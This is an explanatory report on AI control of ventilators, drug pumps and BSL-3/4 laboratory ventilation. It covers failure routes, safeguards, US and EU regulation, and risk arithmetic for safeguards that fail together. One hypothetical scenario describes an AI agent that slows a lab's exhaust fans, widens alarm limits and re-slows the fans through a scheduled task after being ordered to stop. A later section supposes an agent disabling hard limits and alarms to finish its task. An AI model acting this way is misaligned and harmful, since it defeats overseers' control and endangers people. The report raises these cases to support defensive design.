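# AI control of life support and laboratory containment: could it cause deaths, and how likely is that?

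## What AI controls today, and how a controller can kill

Life-support machines take over or steady bodily functions that a patient cannot manage alone, such as breathing or keeping up blood pressure. Ventilation in high-containment laboratories keeps dangerous microbes from escaping. Both rely on closed-loop control, in which a machine repeatedly measures what it regulates and adjusts its output accordingly. A thermostat works the same way, as *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* points out. Doctors applied the technique to an iron lung, an early breathing machine, in the 1950s, long before current artificial intelligence (AI).

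### The control loop

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, divides a closed-loop device into three parts in its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). A sensor measures something in the patient. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, carries out the command. The sensor then measures how the patient's body responds, and the cycle repeats.

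On a ventilator that regulates oxygen, the sensor is usually a pulse oximeter, a clip that uses the colour of the blood to estimate how much oxygen it carries. The clinician sets a target oxygen saturation, perhaps 88 to 95%, and the controller raises or lowers the share of oxygen in the gas. Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020), in *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, note that the clinician acts as the controller in a manually set ventilator's loop. When the clinician walks away, the loop is open and nobody corrects the settings if the patient gets worse. An automatic controller keeps the loop closed. It has to reach the target after it is switched on, but its main job is to bring the patient back to the target after a disturbance, such as a stiffening lung or a disconnected tube.

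The rule inside a controller can be very short. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, review machines that give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One of these set its pump by the formula

rate = 3 × (10 − e) millilitres per hour,

where e is the percentage by which the measured pressure exceeds the target, with the rate limited to between 0 and 60. On target, the pump runs at 30. If pressure is 10% too low it runs at 60, and if pressure is 10% too high it stops. An engineer can work out in advance every command this controller could ever give.

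Timing matters as much as the formula, because a controller that acts on old information corrects an error that has already passed, overshoots, and then corrects the overshoot. Felippe and colleagues put the delay between a change in blood pressure and the drug's effect at 10 to 30 seconds with a sensor inside an artery, and at two to four minutes with an ordinary arm cuff. Von Platen and colleagues describe a 1978 ventilation system, tested on dogs, that oscillated because its blood sensor responded too slowly.

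A containment laboratory has the same three parts on the scale of a building. Biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4) are the two highest grades of protection for work with dangerous microbes. Kurten's *The Complexity of Safety in BSL-4 Labs* calls inward airflow across the containment boundary a core tenet of both. Exhaust fans pull air out of the room, supply fans push air in, and dampers, which are adjustable flaps in the ducts, control the flow. If the exhaust removes 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the supply delivers 900, the room stays at a lower pressure than the corridor, called negative pressure, and the other 100 cubic metres leak in through gaps around doors and pipes.

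If an exhaust fan fails while the supply fan keeps running, the pressure balance reverses and room air flows out. Tight construction makes the pressure harder to hold steady. Flow through a gap rises roughly with the square root of the pressure difference, so halving the area of the gaps means the same imbalance between the fans produces about four times the pressure difference. The building automation system, a network of controllers, therefore has to adjust fans and dampers together and quickly. Kurten, an engineer who designs such buildings, describes a split-second response and adds that every laboratory behaves a little differently.

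### Levels of automation

Equipment with the same control loop can leave very different amounts of work to people. At the lowest level of automation, the machine only advises, and a clinician decides and turns the dial. Von Platen and colleagues place AI at this level, citing a decision-support system for ventilation by Prasad and colleagues. Felippe and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which the controller prepares a dose and waits for a clinician to confirm it. In supervised control, the machine acts by itself while staff watch and can override it. In unsupervised control, nobody is watching closely enough to step in before harm occurs.

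Felippe and colleagues write that human supervision remains essential across current blood-pressure systems. They add that designers want less of it because clinicians who adjust blood-pressure drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure, and a confirmation step brings back some of that delay.

Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. The FDA warns manufacturers about automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's information without checking it, and complacency, in which staff monitor the machine less often because they no longer expect errors. It also warns that people who never make a decision themselves forget how. A ventilator with a nurse nominally in charge may therefore run unsupervised for much of a night shift. Automatic insulin delivery at home is even closer to unsupervised control, since the only possible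 supervisor may be asleep.

### Which equipment is automatic, and which of it has learned

The equipment in the table comes from the FDA's examples of closed-loop functions, apart from the laboratory, which follows Kurten's description.

| Equipment | What the sensor measures | What the controller adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Oxygen in the blood, carbon dioxide in exhaled gas | Oxygen supply and airway pressure |
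| Anaesthesia machine | Exhaled anaesthetic, or electrical activity of the brain | Dose of anaesthetic |
| Blood-pressure system | Blood pressure | Flow of fluid or vasopressor |
| Insulin system | Blood glucose | Dose of insulin |
| Warming or cooling system | Body temperature | Heating or cooling |
| BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory | Air pressure and airflow | Fans and dampers |

Several automated ventilation systems have been on sale for years. Von Platen and colleagues list INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilation mode from the Swiss firm Hamilton Medical that regulates both oxygen and carbon dioxide, and Dräger's SmartCare/PS, which gradually withdraws support as a patient recovers. Many other systems control only one quantity. *Fully automated life support*, a pilot study in healthy pigs, was motivated by that limitation.

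An automatic controller is not necessarily a learned one. A conventional controller chooses commands by a rule that somebody wrote, while a learned controller's rule comes from fitting a model to data. The ventilator controllers that von Platen and colleagues describe use equations, clinical rules or mathematical models of the lungs. Some adapt to each patient by re-estimating a few numbers within a structure that engineers designed. AI appears in that review only as a future prospect. Felippe and colleagues, writing six years later, sort blood-pressure controllers into five families, none of which is a family of learned controllers. (One is labelled "multi-agent", which there means several drugs at once, not AI agents.) Neither review covers every product, so a learned controller could be in use without appearing in them.

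FDA guidance lists machine learning as one way to design a controller, alongside mathematical models and decision tables. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the training data and show that the patients in it resemble those the device will treat. The guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but the FDA invites manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency.

Early in 2026, Reuters reported that 1,357 AI devices had FDA authorisation. By the autumn the list had grown to 1,614 entries, 76.2% of them in radiology, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Some products appear more than once, and Alshahrani estimates that the list contains 1,195 separate devices.

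A device's function matters more here than its medical specialty. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries by function. Of these, 780 interpret images or signals, and another 380 give clinicians alerts or predictions. Only 104, or 7.7%, help to plan, guide or deliver treatment. The 104 include devices for radiotherapy planning, surgical navigation and implant sizing, so even fewer control therapy. Radiology accounts for 67 of the 104, neurology for 15 and all other fields for the remaining 22.

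Alshahrani counts 30 entries in anaesthesiology, the specialty closest to life support. Of the 22 from 2023 or later, 11 are home tests for sleep apnoea and four analyse lung sounds.

These figures come from a list on the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is not comprehensive. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it could miss a ventilator whose summary lacks those terms. As of the 2025 version of the page, the agency was also still looking for a way to mark devices that contain large language models.

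Such lists would not show AI in laboratory containment, because a building's ventilation is not a medical device. Kurten describes fans, dampers, building automation and interlocks (mechanisms that block a dangerous state whatever the controller commands), but mentions no AI. Whether any laboratory has since added AI to that control loop is an open question.

### Three routes to a death

An ordinary hardware or software fault can kill even when no AI is involved. Suppose a pump gives norepinephrine, a vasopressor, to a patient after major surgery, and its controller reads blood pressure from a finger cuff. The patient's hands grow cold and the cuff loses its signal. The software keeps using the last reading, which was low. Felippe and colleagues warn that holding the last value may be acceptable for a very short gap but becomes hazardous over a long one.

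The controller now has an error that never shrinks. Many such controllers set the pump's speed partly from the sum of past errors, which grows with every cycle, so the pump runs faster and faster. The patient's true pressure climbs far above the target, an artery in the brain bursts, and the patient dies of the bleeding. A patient can also get too little of the drug. If the link between controller and pump breaks, as Felippe and colleagues report from two studies, a needed dose may never arrive.

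A more sophisticated controller does not necessarily work better. One research group took a working two-drug controller called DIVA and added a layer that sped up or slowed down injections according to the trend in blood pressure. The typical distance between blood pressure and its target rose from 9.5% to 13.1%. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the new layer reacted to noise in the finger-cuff signal and overshot.

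A learned controller can give a wrong command even when every sensor and valve in the device works. For example, a ventilator's controller might learn from the records of several thousand intensive-care patients, in almost all of whom faster breathing lowered carbon dioxide. The ventilator might then treat a patient with severe asthma, whose narrowed airways let air out slowly. When carbon dioxide rises, the controller increases the breathing rate, so each new breath begins before the previous one has left the lungs. Trapped air builds up and presses on the veins that return blood to the heart. Carbon dioxide rises again and the controller increases the rate again, until blood pressure collapses and the heart stops.

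A hand-written rule could make this mistake too. Von Platen and colleagues note that a controller that targets only carbon dioxide may need volumes or pressures that injure the lungs, and that many modern systems therefore put hard limits on both. But engineers can read a hand-written rule beforehand and work out what it would do to a patient with asthma. With a learned rule, they depend much more on testing, and a kind of patient who was rare in the training data may well be rare in the tests.

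The third possibility is an AI agent, a language model that has tools and acts over many steps with little human input. Here, a runaway agent is one that does something its operators did not authorise and does not stop when it should. Suppose a research institute connects an agent to its building automation system to reduce the electricity bill, and tells it to leave the laboratories alone. The exhaust fans of the BSL-3 suite use more power than anything else in the building, so the agent slows them down. When an alarm goes off, the agent widens the alarm limits, which it has permission to edit. An engineer notices, restores the fan speed and orders the agent to stop, but a scheduled task that the agent created earlier slows the fans again overnight.

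Exhaust and supply airflows are now so nearly equal that opening a door can send air out of the laboratory. On most nights this would harm nobody, but a flask of bacteria has broken on the laboratory floor. A cleaner in the corridor, who wears no respirator, inhales droplets from the spill, falls ill and dies.

That chain is longer than the other two, and it needs a coincidence. A hardwired interlock that cut the supply fans whenever the exhaust slowed would have broken it. Neither the cold finger nor the asthma would stop an alarm from working, but an agent that can write to both the fans and the alarm limits can create the danger and remove the warning in the same course of action. Engineers call a single event that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure, and it undermines any estimate that treats those safeguards as independent.

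The routes also differ in how much existing equipment they could affect. Ordinary faults can occur in every closed-loop device now in use. Learned-controller errors can occur only where a learned controller is in charge of treatment, which the FDA's list suggests is uncommon. The runaway case requires a language model with authority to issue commands, and none of the designs that von Platen, Felippe and their colleagues catalogue includes one.

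### One patient, many patients, an outbreak

A ventilator or a drug pump treats one patient at a time, so a fault peculiar to one machine can normally kill only one person, but a flaw in shared software can kill patients on many machines. If a flaw killed one patient in every 10,000 days of use, a hospital with 20 affected ventilators running would have one death in about 500 days, and might well attribute it to the patient's illness. Across 20,000 ventilators, the same flaw would kill two people a day. An update could introduce it everywhere within hours. A changed component from another supplier could also introduce it, which is one reason the FDA asks manufacturers to track such changes.

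A learned controller has a further weakness of this sort, because every copy of the model would mishandle the same kind of patient. The resulting deaths would be spread over many hospitals and months, so the pattern would be harder to see, but there would also be time to correct the fault. A faulty update, or a runaway agent with access to a whole fleet, could cause deaths all at once.

In an outbreak, the number of machines no longer limits the number of deaths, which depends instead on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 0.5, a single infection leads to an average of two cases, including the first, before transmission stops. If R is 2 and nobody intervenes, the tenth round of transmission alone produces about 1,000 cases. Failed containment causes at most the first infection, and the microbe and the public-health response determine how many follow.

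"Catastrophic" is most useful for describing harm that reaches many people before anyone can stop it. One patient's death is not catastrophic in this sense, even if it was avoidable. A fault shared by many machines is catastrophic if it kills dozens of patients before hospitals can withdraw the machines, but not if staff trace the problem after the second death. An escape from a laboratory is catastrophic if the infection spreads through the community and causes many severe illnesses or deaths, but not if it infects only one worker.

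## Safeguards between a wrong command and a death

Engineers who design life-support equipment assume that a controller will sometimes give a wrong command, so they put safeguards between the controller and the patient. Each safeguard can detect only certain errors, and the fault that caused the wrong command may also have disabled the safeguard.

### One command inside a ventilator

Suppose a patient with pneumonia needs 60% oxygen to keep her blood oxygen saturation at 91%. The clip on her finger slips, room light reaches its detector, and the ventilator receives a reading of 99%. Her target range is 88 to 95%, so the controller lowers the oxygen step by step towards the 21% in ordinary air, and she will probably die if nothing stops it.

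The ventilator has a second control loop, but it does not protect the patient from a wrong command. Von Platen and colleagues distinguish loops that regulate the patient from loops inside the device, such as the one that keeps the oxygen in the gas at the set value. This inner loop compares the gas with the command, so if the command is 21%, it delivers 21% even if the patient needs more.

A plausibility check on the sensor could catch the error at its source. The software can reject a reading that is physically impossible, changes faster than blood can, or comes with a distorted pulse wave. Many sensors grade the quality of their own signal. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how that grade reaches the controller and how the controller responds when the signal is poor or missing. It also notes that a sensor good enough for a bedside display may not be good enough to drive a controller.

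A jump from 91 to 99% within two seconds would fail such a check, but a slow drift or a steady false reading might pass. An ordinary pulse oximeter cannot distinguish blood carrying carbon monoxide from blood carrying oxygen, so it can show a normal value in someone with carbon monoxide poisoning. Only a different kind of measurement, such as a blood test, would reveal the error.

The next safeguard is a set of hard limits that apply whatever the sensor reads. The FDA suggests upper and lower limits on what a device delivers, on how fast that amount can change, and on the total over time, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to. In one of its examples, a machine that supplies oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen. That minimum would not save this patient, who needs almost three times as much.

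A clinician could set the patient's minimum oxygen concentration at 50%, but the controller would then have little room to reduce oxygen as she recovered, which is much of its purpose. Limiting how fast the controller can change the concentration would interfere less. If it can lower oxygen by no more than two percentage points a minute, the fall from 60% to 21% takes almost 20 minutes, and somebody may notice in that time.

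Many devices also have a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that the control software must reset at short, regular intervals. If the software freezes, the resets stop, and the watchdog restarts the processor or puts the device into a safe state. After a wrong command, the software still runs normally and resets the timer on schedule, so the watchdog does not intervene.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, has a similar limit. It requires manufacturers to plan, test and maintain their code by a documented process, with the most requirements for software whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. It does not set a maximum failure rate, and code that meets every requirement can still act on a false reading.

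If the device detects a fault, it should switch to a simpler, safer fallback mode. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for closed-loop controllers of bodily functions, requires manufacturers to define that mode. They must also specify how the loop should respond, analyse the disturbances it could meet, and record its main variables. The FDA recommends following this standard or an equivalent method.

The right fallback depends on the treatment. An insulin pump can often stop for a while without danger, but a ventilator cannot. This ventilator might return to 60% oxygen, the last value a clinician chose. The FDA describes a drug pump that loses its sensor, continues at a preset rate and notifies the staff. It also says that a fallback mode should not hinder staff from taking over and should be designed to allow for the time they need to react. A fallback doesn't help if the false reading passed the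 plausibility check, because the device then detects no fault.

Alarms vary greatly in how independent they are of the controller. The low-saturation alarm on this ventilator uses the same loose clip as the controller, so it stays silent. An oxygen analyser in the breathing tube has its own sensor and could sound when the gas falls below 50% oxygen. A third alarm can work even with the false reading. The FDA recommends that a device warn staff when it approaches its safe limits or cannot control the variable, for instance when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. Here the pattern would be reversed, with the oxygen at its minimum and the reading still above the target range. A separate standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers how alarms should sound and look and how manufacturers should test them.

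When the mains fail, the ventilator's battery provides backup power until the hospital's generators start. The danger may come when the controller restarts with old settings or without a valid reading. The FDA therefore recommends entrance criteria, which are conditions that the patient's data must meet before automatic control begins.

The last safeguard is manual ventilation. A nurse disconnects the ventilator, attaches a self-inflating bag to the breathing tube and squeezes it ten or twelve times a minute, with extra oxygen from a wall outlet or a cylinder. The bag shares no sensor, software or power supply with the ventilator, so hardly any fault in the machine can disable it. But each patient needs someone to squeeze the bag. In a unit with one nurse for every two patients, a faulty update that stopped all the ventilators at once would leave half the patients waiting for someone to ventilate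 them.

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to list the hazards, estimate and reduce the risk of each, check that the reduction worked, and keep monitoring after the device is on sale. It also ranks the ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, then protective mechanisms such as limits and alarms, and then warnings and training.

Manufacturers can test many of these safeguards without a patient. The FDA describes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real device to a computer model of a patient. They can disconnect the sensor, block the pump or make the simulated patient deteriorate suddenly, and see which safeguards respond.

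### One command in a BSL-4 laboratory

In the laboratory from the previous section, exhaust fans remove 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour and supply fans deliver 900, so 100 leak inwards. If the building automation system commands the exhaust down to 600, the supply fans deliver 300 more than the exhaust removes, and the excess leaks out through gaps around doors and pipes. By the square-root rule for gaps, a leak three times as large needs a pressure difference about nine times as large, now pushing outwards. A real supply fan would deliver somewhat less against that pressure, but the leak would still be outwards.

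If a wrong command weakens a room's exhaust, the room's controller may correct the pressure within seconds. It measures the pressure in that room alone and can close the supply damper. It cannot correct the pressure if the wrong command changed its pressure target.

A fan interlock, which stops the supply fan whenever the exhaust moves too little air, is cruder and harder to defeat. With the supply off, even a slowed exhaust fan draws air inwards. No network command can override a hardwired interlock, such as an airflow switch that cuts power to the supply fan, but anyone who can edit the building automation program can remove an interlock that exists only in its code. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s, relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks.

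Isolation dampers are airtight valves that seal the ducts. With the fans off and the dampers shut, any further leakage depends on how airtight the room is. Operators can check this with a pressure decay test, in which they change the pressure in the sealed room and measure how quickly it returns to normal.

High-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters clean the exhaust. They remove at least 99.97% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the size that is hardest to catch. A filter has no settings, so no controller can switch it off. But air that escapes around a door bypasses the filter.

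Air escaping from a laboratory can make people outside ill only if it contains microbes, and normally it contains none. Staff in BSL-4 laboratories either work through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed cabinet or wear full-body suits and work at ventilated cabinets. In both types of laboratory, a reversed airflow releases microbes only if someone has also spilled a culture or a cabinet has leaked. However, some cabinets connect to the building's exhaust ducts, so a command that weakens the room's containment may also weaken the cabinet's.

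The suits draw breathing air from a separate supply and keep it at a higher pressure than the room, so a small tear leaks outwards. This protects the wearer if the room's airflow reverses, but a colleague in the corridor without a respirator would still be at risk. The suit's air supply is also life support, so a wrong command to it could endanger a healthy worker even without exposure to a microbe.

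The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) sets out how operators of US BSL-4 laboratories that use or store select agents (microbes and toxins on a federal list) must show that such safeguards work. In the central test, operators simulate the failure of a supply or exhaust fan, switch to emergency power and then switch back. They must show that no air flows out across the containment boundary at any stage.

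| When | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Before opening, then every 365 days | Fan failure, transfer to emergency power and back, all alarms, pressure gauges, filters, cabinets, main and backup breathing air |
| Routinely, with no fixed interval | Interlocks between exhaust and supply fans, door interlocks, manual overrides, backup power, cracks and leaks in the boundary |
| After a major change | The ventilation again, for instance after work on fans, dampers or control systems, or a change to the automation logic |
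| After a major problem | The ventilation again, for instance after repeated failures, faulty alarms or a failed interlock |

Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program use a checklist of the same items, marking each "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The policy is demanding, but its fan tests cover equipment that breaks or loses power, not a working fan that receives a wrong command. It also sets no fixed interval for testing the interlocks that would stop such a command.

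The other weakness is that operators may use pressure records from the building automation system to show that airflow did not reverse. If the system has misread the pressure, or somebody has altered its records, a failed test can appear to have succeeded. Recalibrating the gauges and the automation system every year reduces the risk of misreadings but not of altered records.

### What changes when the controller uses AI

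A learned controller stays the same between updates, but its commands can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists this problem, called model drift, among the main risks of AI in physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the document with eight other US and foreign agencies. The document defines operational technology as programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems.

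Updating the model is the usual remedy for drift, but it can also weaken the safeguards around the model. Suppose an old controller held its output steady whenever a reading was missing, and the device detected lost sensors by checking for a frozen output. A new version estimates the missing reading and keeps adjusting its output. It may perform better on every clinical measure, but the device can no longer detect a lost sensor. The manufacturer would find this only by testing the new model together with the old safeguards.

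Device makers in the United States can get approval for such updates in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan as part of the marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application for each one. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Such a plan could get a correction to the asthma patient's ventilator within days, but it also makes the manufacturer's own testing the main check on each update.

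Under the Federal Select Agent Program's policy, any change to the logic of a BSL-4 laboratory's building automation system counts as a major change, so the operator must verify the ventilation again. If retraining a model counts as a change of logic, a laboratory that retrained its controller every week would have to repeat the fan-failure tests every week, which would make frequent updates impractical. The policy does not mention AI, so an operator could argue that a retrained model is new data within unchanged logic. An AI agent that adjusted only pressure targets and alarm limits might not change the logic at all but could still reverse the airflow.

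The agent may also be able to change the safeguards themselves, as in the earlier example of the electricity bill. So the number of safeguards in a laboratory matters less than how many of them the agent's network account can change. The agent may be able to change limits, alarm settings and logs, but it cannot change a hardwired fan interlock, a HEPA filter or a separate pressure gauge with its own bell.

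CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. An AI system that only receives data can still give bad advice, but it cannot move a damper itself. Where AI controls equipment, CISA advises operators to keep a person involved, define safe operating limits and provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends recording the AI's actions under a separate identity, so investigators can distinguish them from those of staff.

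CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It says they typically run on the business network, perhaps using exported data, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines.

CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow for equipment with strict timing, which could include the fans and dampers of a containment laboratory. This is another reason to keep AI separate from such equipment. If a language model did take part in ventilation, it would more likely choose targets for a conventional controller to follow. A useful safeguard would then be for the controller to refuse any target that would reverse the airflow, provided the model cannot edit that rule.

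### How far staff can serve as a backup

Several of these safeguards depend on a person hearing an alarm and acting. One objection is that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

The FDA shares this concern and notes that a closed-loop device can hide a warning sign even from attentive staff. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a controller raises the dose of vasopressor to compensate. The patient's blood pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm never sounds. Without the controller, the nurse would have heard the alarm or noticed the repeated need for a higher dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much they are delivering and have already delivered, with alarms where necessary.

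According to CISA, operators of industrial equipment face similar problems. They may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, or miss a warning because the AI missed it. False alarms add to the difficulty. A fault detector that checked a ventilator once a minute and gave a false alarm in 0.1% of checks would produce about 525 false alarms a year. If the ventilator had one real fault that year, staff who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time.

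*A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, a paper on testing automated fluid systems, also cites concerns that closed-loop devices could give caregivers a false sense of security. All of these are warnings from regulators and engineers. They explain why staff might miss a failure but include no data on how often staff do, so they can't be used to estimate the share of failures that nurses catch.

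How much staff can help also depends on how quickly the harm develops. A wrong dose of a vasopressor could harm the patient before anyone reached the bed, so the device needs hard limits that work without staff. In the earlier example the oxygen falls slowly, so a nurse has a realistic chance of noticing.

If a device's instructions rely on users to recognise danger and prevent harm, the FDA asks for test results showing that this reliance is adequate. It does not accept a warning label as proof that staff will step in. The agency suggests testing for complacency and automation bias, and notes that some errors may appear only when staff use the device in a real clinic. It also suggests training in which staff experience an automation failure, including a failed alarm.

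Unlike extra software, a nurse who walks past the bed can check the patient without relying on the ventilator's sensors, and may see that the clip has slipped or that the patient's lips are blue. CISA similarly suggests training staff at industrial plants to check AI output with their own senses or a separate instrument. In a hospital, this works only if someone comes to the bed, so it is a stronger argument for regular checks on the patient than for having someone watch a screen.

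### Rules for devices and for buildings

The closed-loop guidance is advice, so manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law. But binding rules require US manufacturers to control how they design and test devices. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices.

Rules for generative AI, the type that includes language models, are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and invited public comments, but the paper sets no new requirements. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a scale that combines a device's autonomy with the harm a wrong output could cause. The scale would run from providing a risk score to acting alone, for instance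 by prescribing a drug. An agent in charge of a ventilator would rank near the top for both autonomy and potential harm.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This is easier to justify for a tool that drafts X-ray reports for a radiologist to check than for one that runs a ventilator, where monitoring after sale may detect an error only once it has injured someone.

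Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) quotes Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, as saying the aim is "formal policy guidance". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. For now, the FDA is applying its existing rules, which base scrutiny on a device's intended use and risks.

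In the European Union, medical devices with AI must already comply with medical device law and will also have to comply with the AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements, which include human oversight and protection against cyberattack, apply to "high-risk" systems. Device makers had hoped for separate treatment, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept AI-enabled medical devices in the high-risk group.

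The same agreement gave them more time. According to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists both new dates as enacted law. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had recommended the postponement for medical technology, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026).

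Neither system covers laboratory ventilation as clearly, because it is not a medical device. The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it does not clearly include a laboratory's fans. US operators of BSL-4 laboratories must satisfy the Federal Select Agent Program, whose policy covers changes to automation but does not address AI. CISA's recommendations address AI in building systems but are voluntary.

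## Calculating how often a protected system should fail

A well-protected ventilator should cause deaths so rarely that its manufacturer cannot measure the rate before selling it. Engineers therefore estimate it from quantities that are easier to measure: how often the controller gives a dangerous command, and how often each safeguard fails to stop one.

### Safety integrity levels

A safeguard such as a hard limit is idle most of the time. Each time it has to act is called a demand, and its probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails. If a boiler overheats 20 times and its cut-off switch fails once, the estimate is 1 in 20.

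IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. The ranges below come from a summary by PR electronics, an instrument maker.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
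| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to safeguards that rarely have to act, which Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker, takes to mean at most once a year. The hourly figures apply to equipment in frequent or constant use, such as a ventilator's controller, which runs all the time and so has no separate demands to count. At SIL 4, the controller would have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

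Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* defines the average probability of failure on demand as the rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. Multiplying both sides by the demand rate gives the accident rate behind one safeguard. With several safeguards the formula becomes

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ,

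where each P is the probability that one safeguard fails on demand. The formula is valid only if the safeguards are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several mediocre safeguards can produce a very low estimate of risk. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, gives an example in which a fault in a steam control loop could rupture a distillation column and start a fire. Most of the factors in its table are only 0.1, but their product is 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Almost all of that reassurance depends on the factors being independent.

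### A ventilator with two safeguards

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a ventilator's controller gives one dangerous command per 10,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient on a ventilator for one day. A hard limit fails to block such a command 1 time in 100, and staff then miss it 1 time in 10. If the patient dies whenever both fail, the death rate is

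1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000,

or one death per 10 million patient-days. A single ventilator in constant use would reach that total after about 27,000 years, and a fleet of 20,000 would reach it in 500 days.

Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the hard limit. A corrupted settings file, for example, might contain both the target and the limit. The limit fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest, so its overall probability of failure is

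0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

The death rate rises about sixfold, to one per 1.7 million patient-days. Improving the limit so that it fails 1 time in 1,000 would prevent about 14% of these deaths, because the shared fault would remain. If the safeguards were independent, the same improvement would prevent 90%.

In the third case, an AI agent can edit the hard limit, the alarm settings and the display that staff rely on. The 1 in 100 figure came from tests in which nothing was trying to change the limit. Like the laboratory agent that slowed the fans and widened the alarm limits, this agent may disable the safeguards to finish its task.

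The correct calculation uses the probability that the limit fails given this particular command, and the probability that staff miss the command given that the limit has failed. If the agent always disables both safeguards, both probabilities are 1 and every dangerous command is fatal. The table shows the results if the agent disables both only some of the time.

| Assumption | Patient-days per death | Deaths a year on 20,000 ventilators |
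|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are independent | 10 million | 0.7 |
| 5% of dangerous commands also disable the hard limit | 1.7 million | 4 |
| Agent disables both safeguards in 1% of cases | 910,000 | 8 |
| Agent disables both in 10% of cases | 99,000 | 74 |
| Agent disables both every time | 10,000 | 730 |

The share in the last three rows determines the result, and an engineer cannot look it up in a component catalogue. It depends on the agent's instructions, its permissions and the model behind it, and may change when any of them does. A safeguard that the agent cannot influence still reduces the risk by its full factor. If a nurse who regularly examines the patient in person catches nine in ten dangerous commands, whatever the screen shows, the figure in the last row falls from 730 deaths a year to 73.

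### How separate safeguards fail together

Two safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts and nobody tampers with them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. They explain that if each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, both will usually fail together more often than the 1 in a million given by multiplying the two rates. This is because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other.

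Suppose that 1 patient in 100 is hard to treat, and that each of two programs fails on 10% of those patients and never on anyone else. Each program then fails on 1 patient in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those two rates suggests that both fail on 1 patient in 1,000,000, but the actual figure is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. The patient with severe asthma in the earlier example could be one of the hard patients for two learned models if both were trained on few patients like her.

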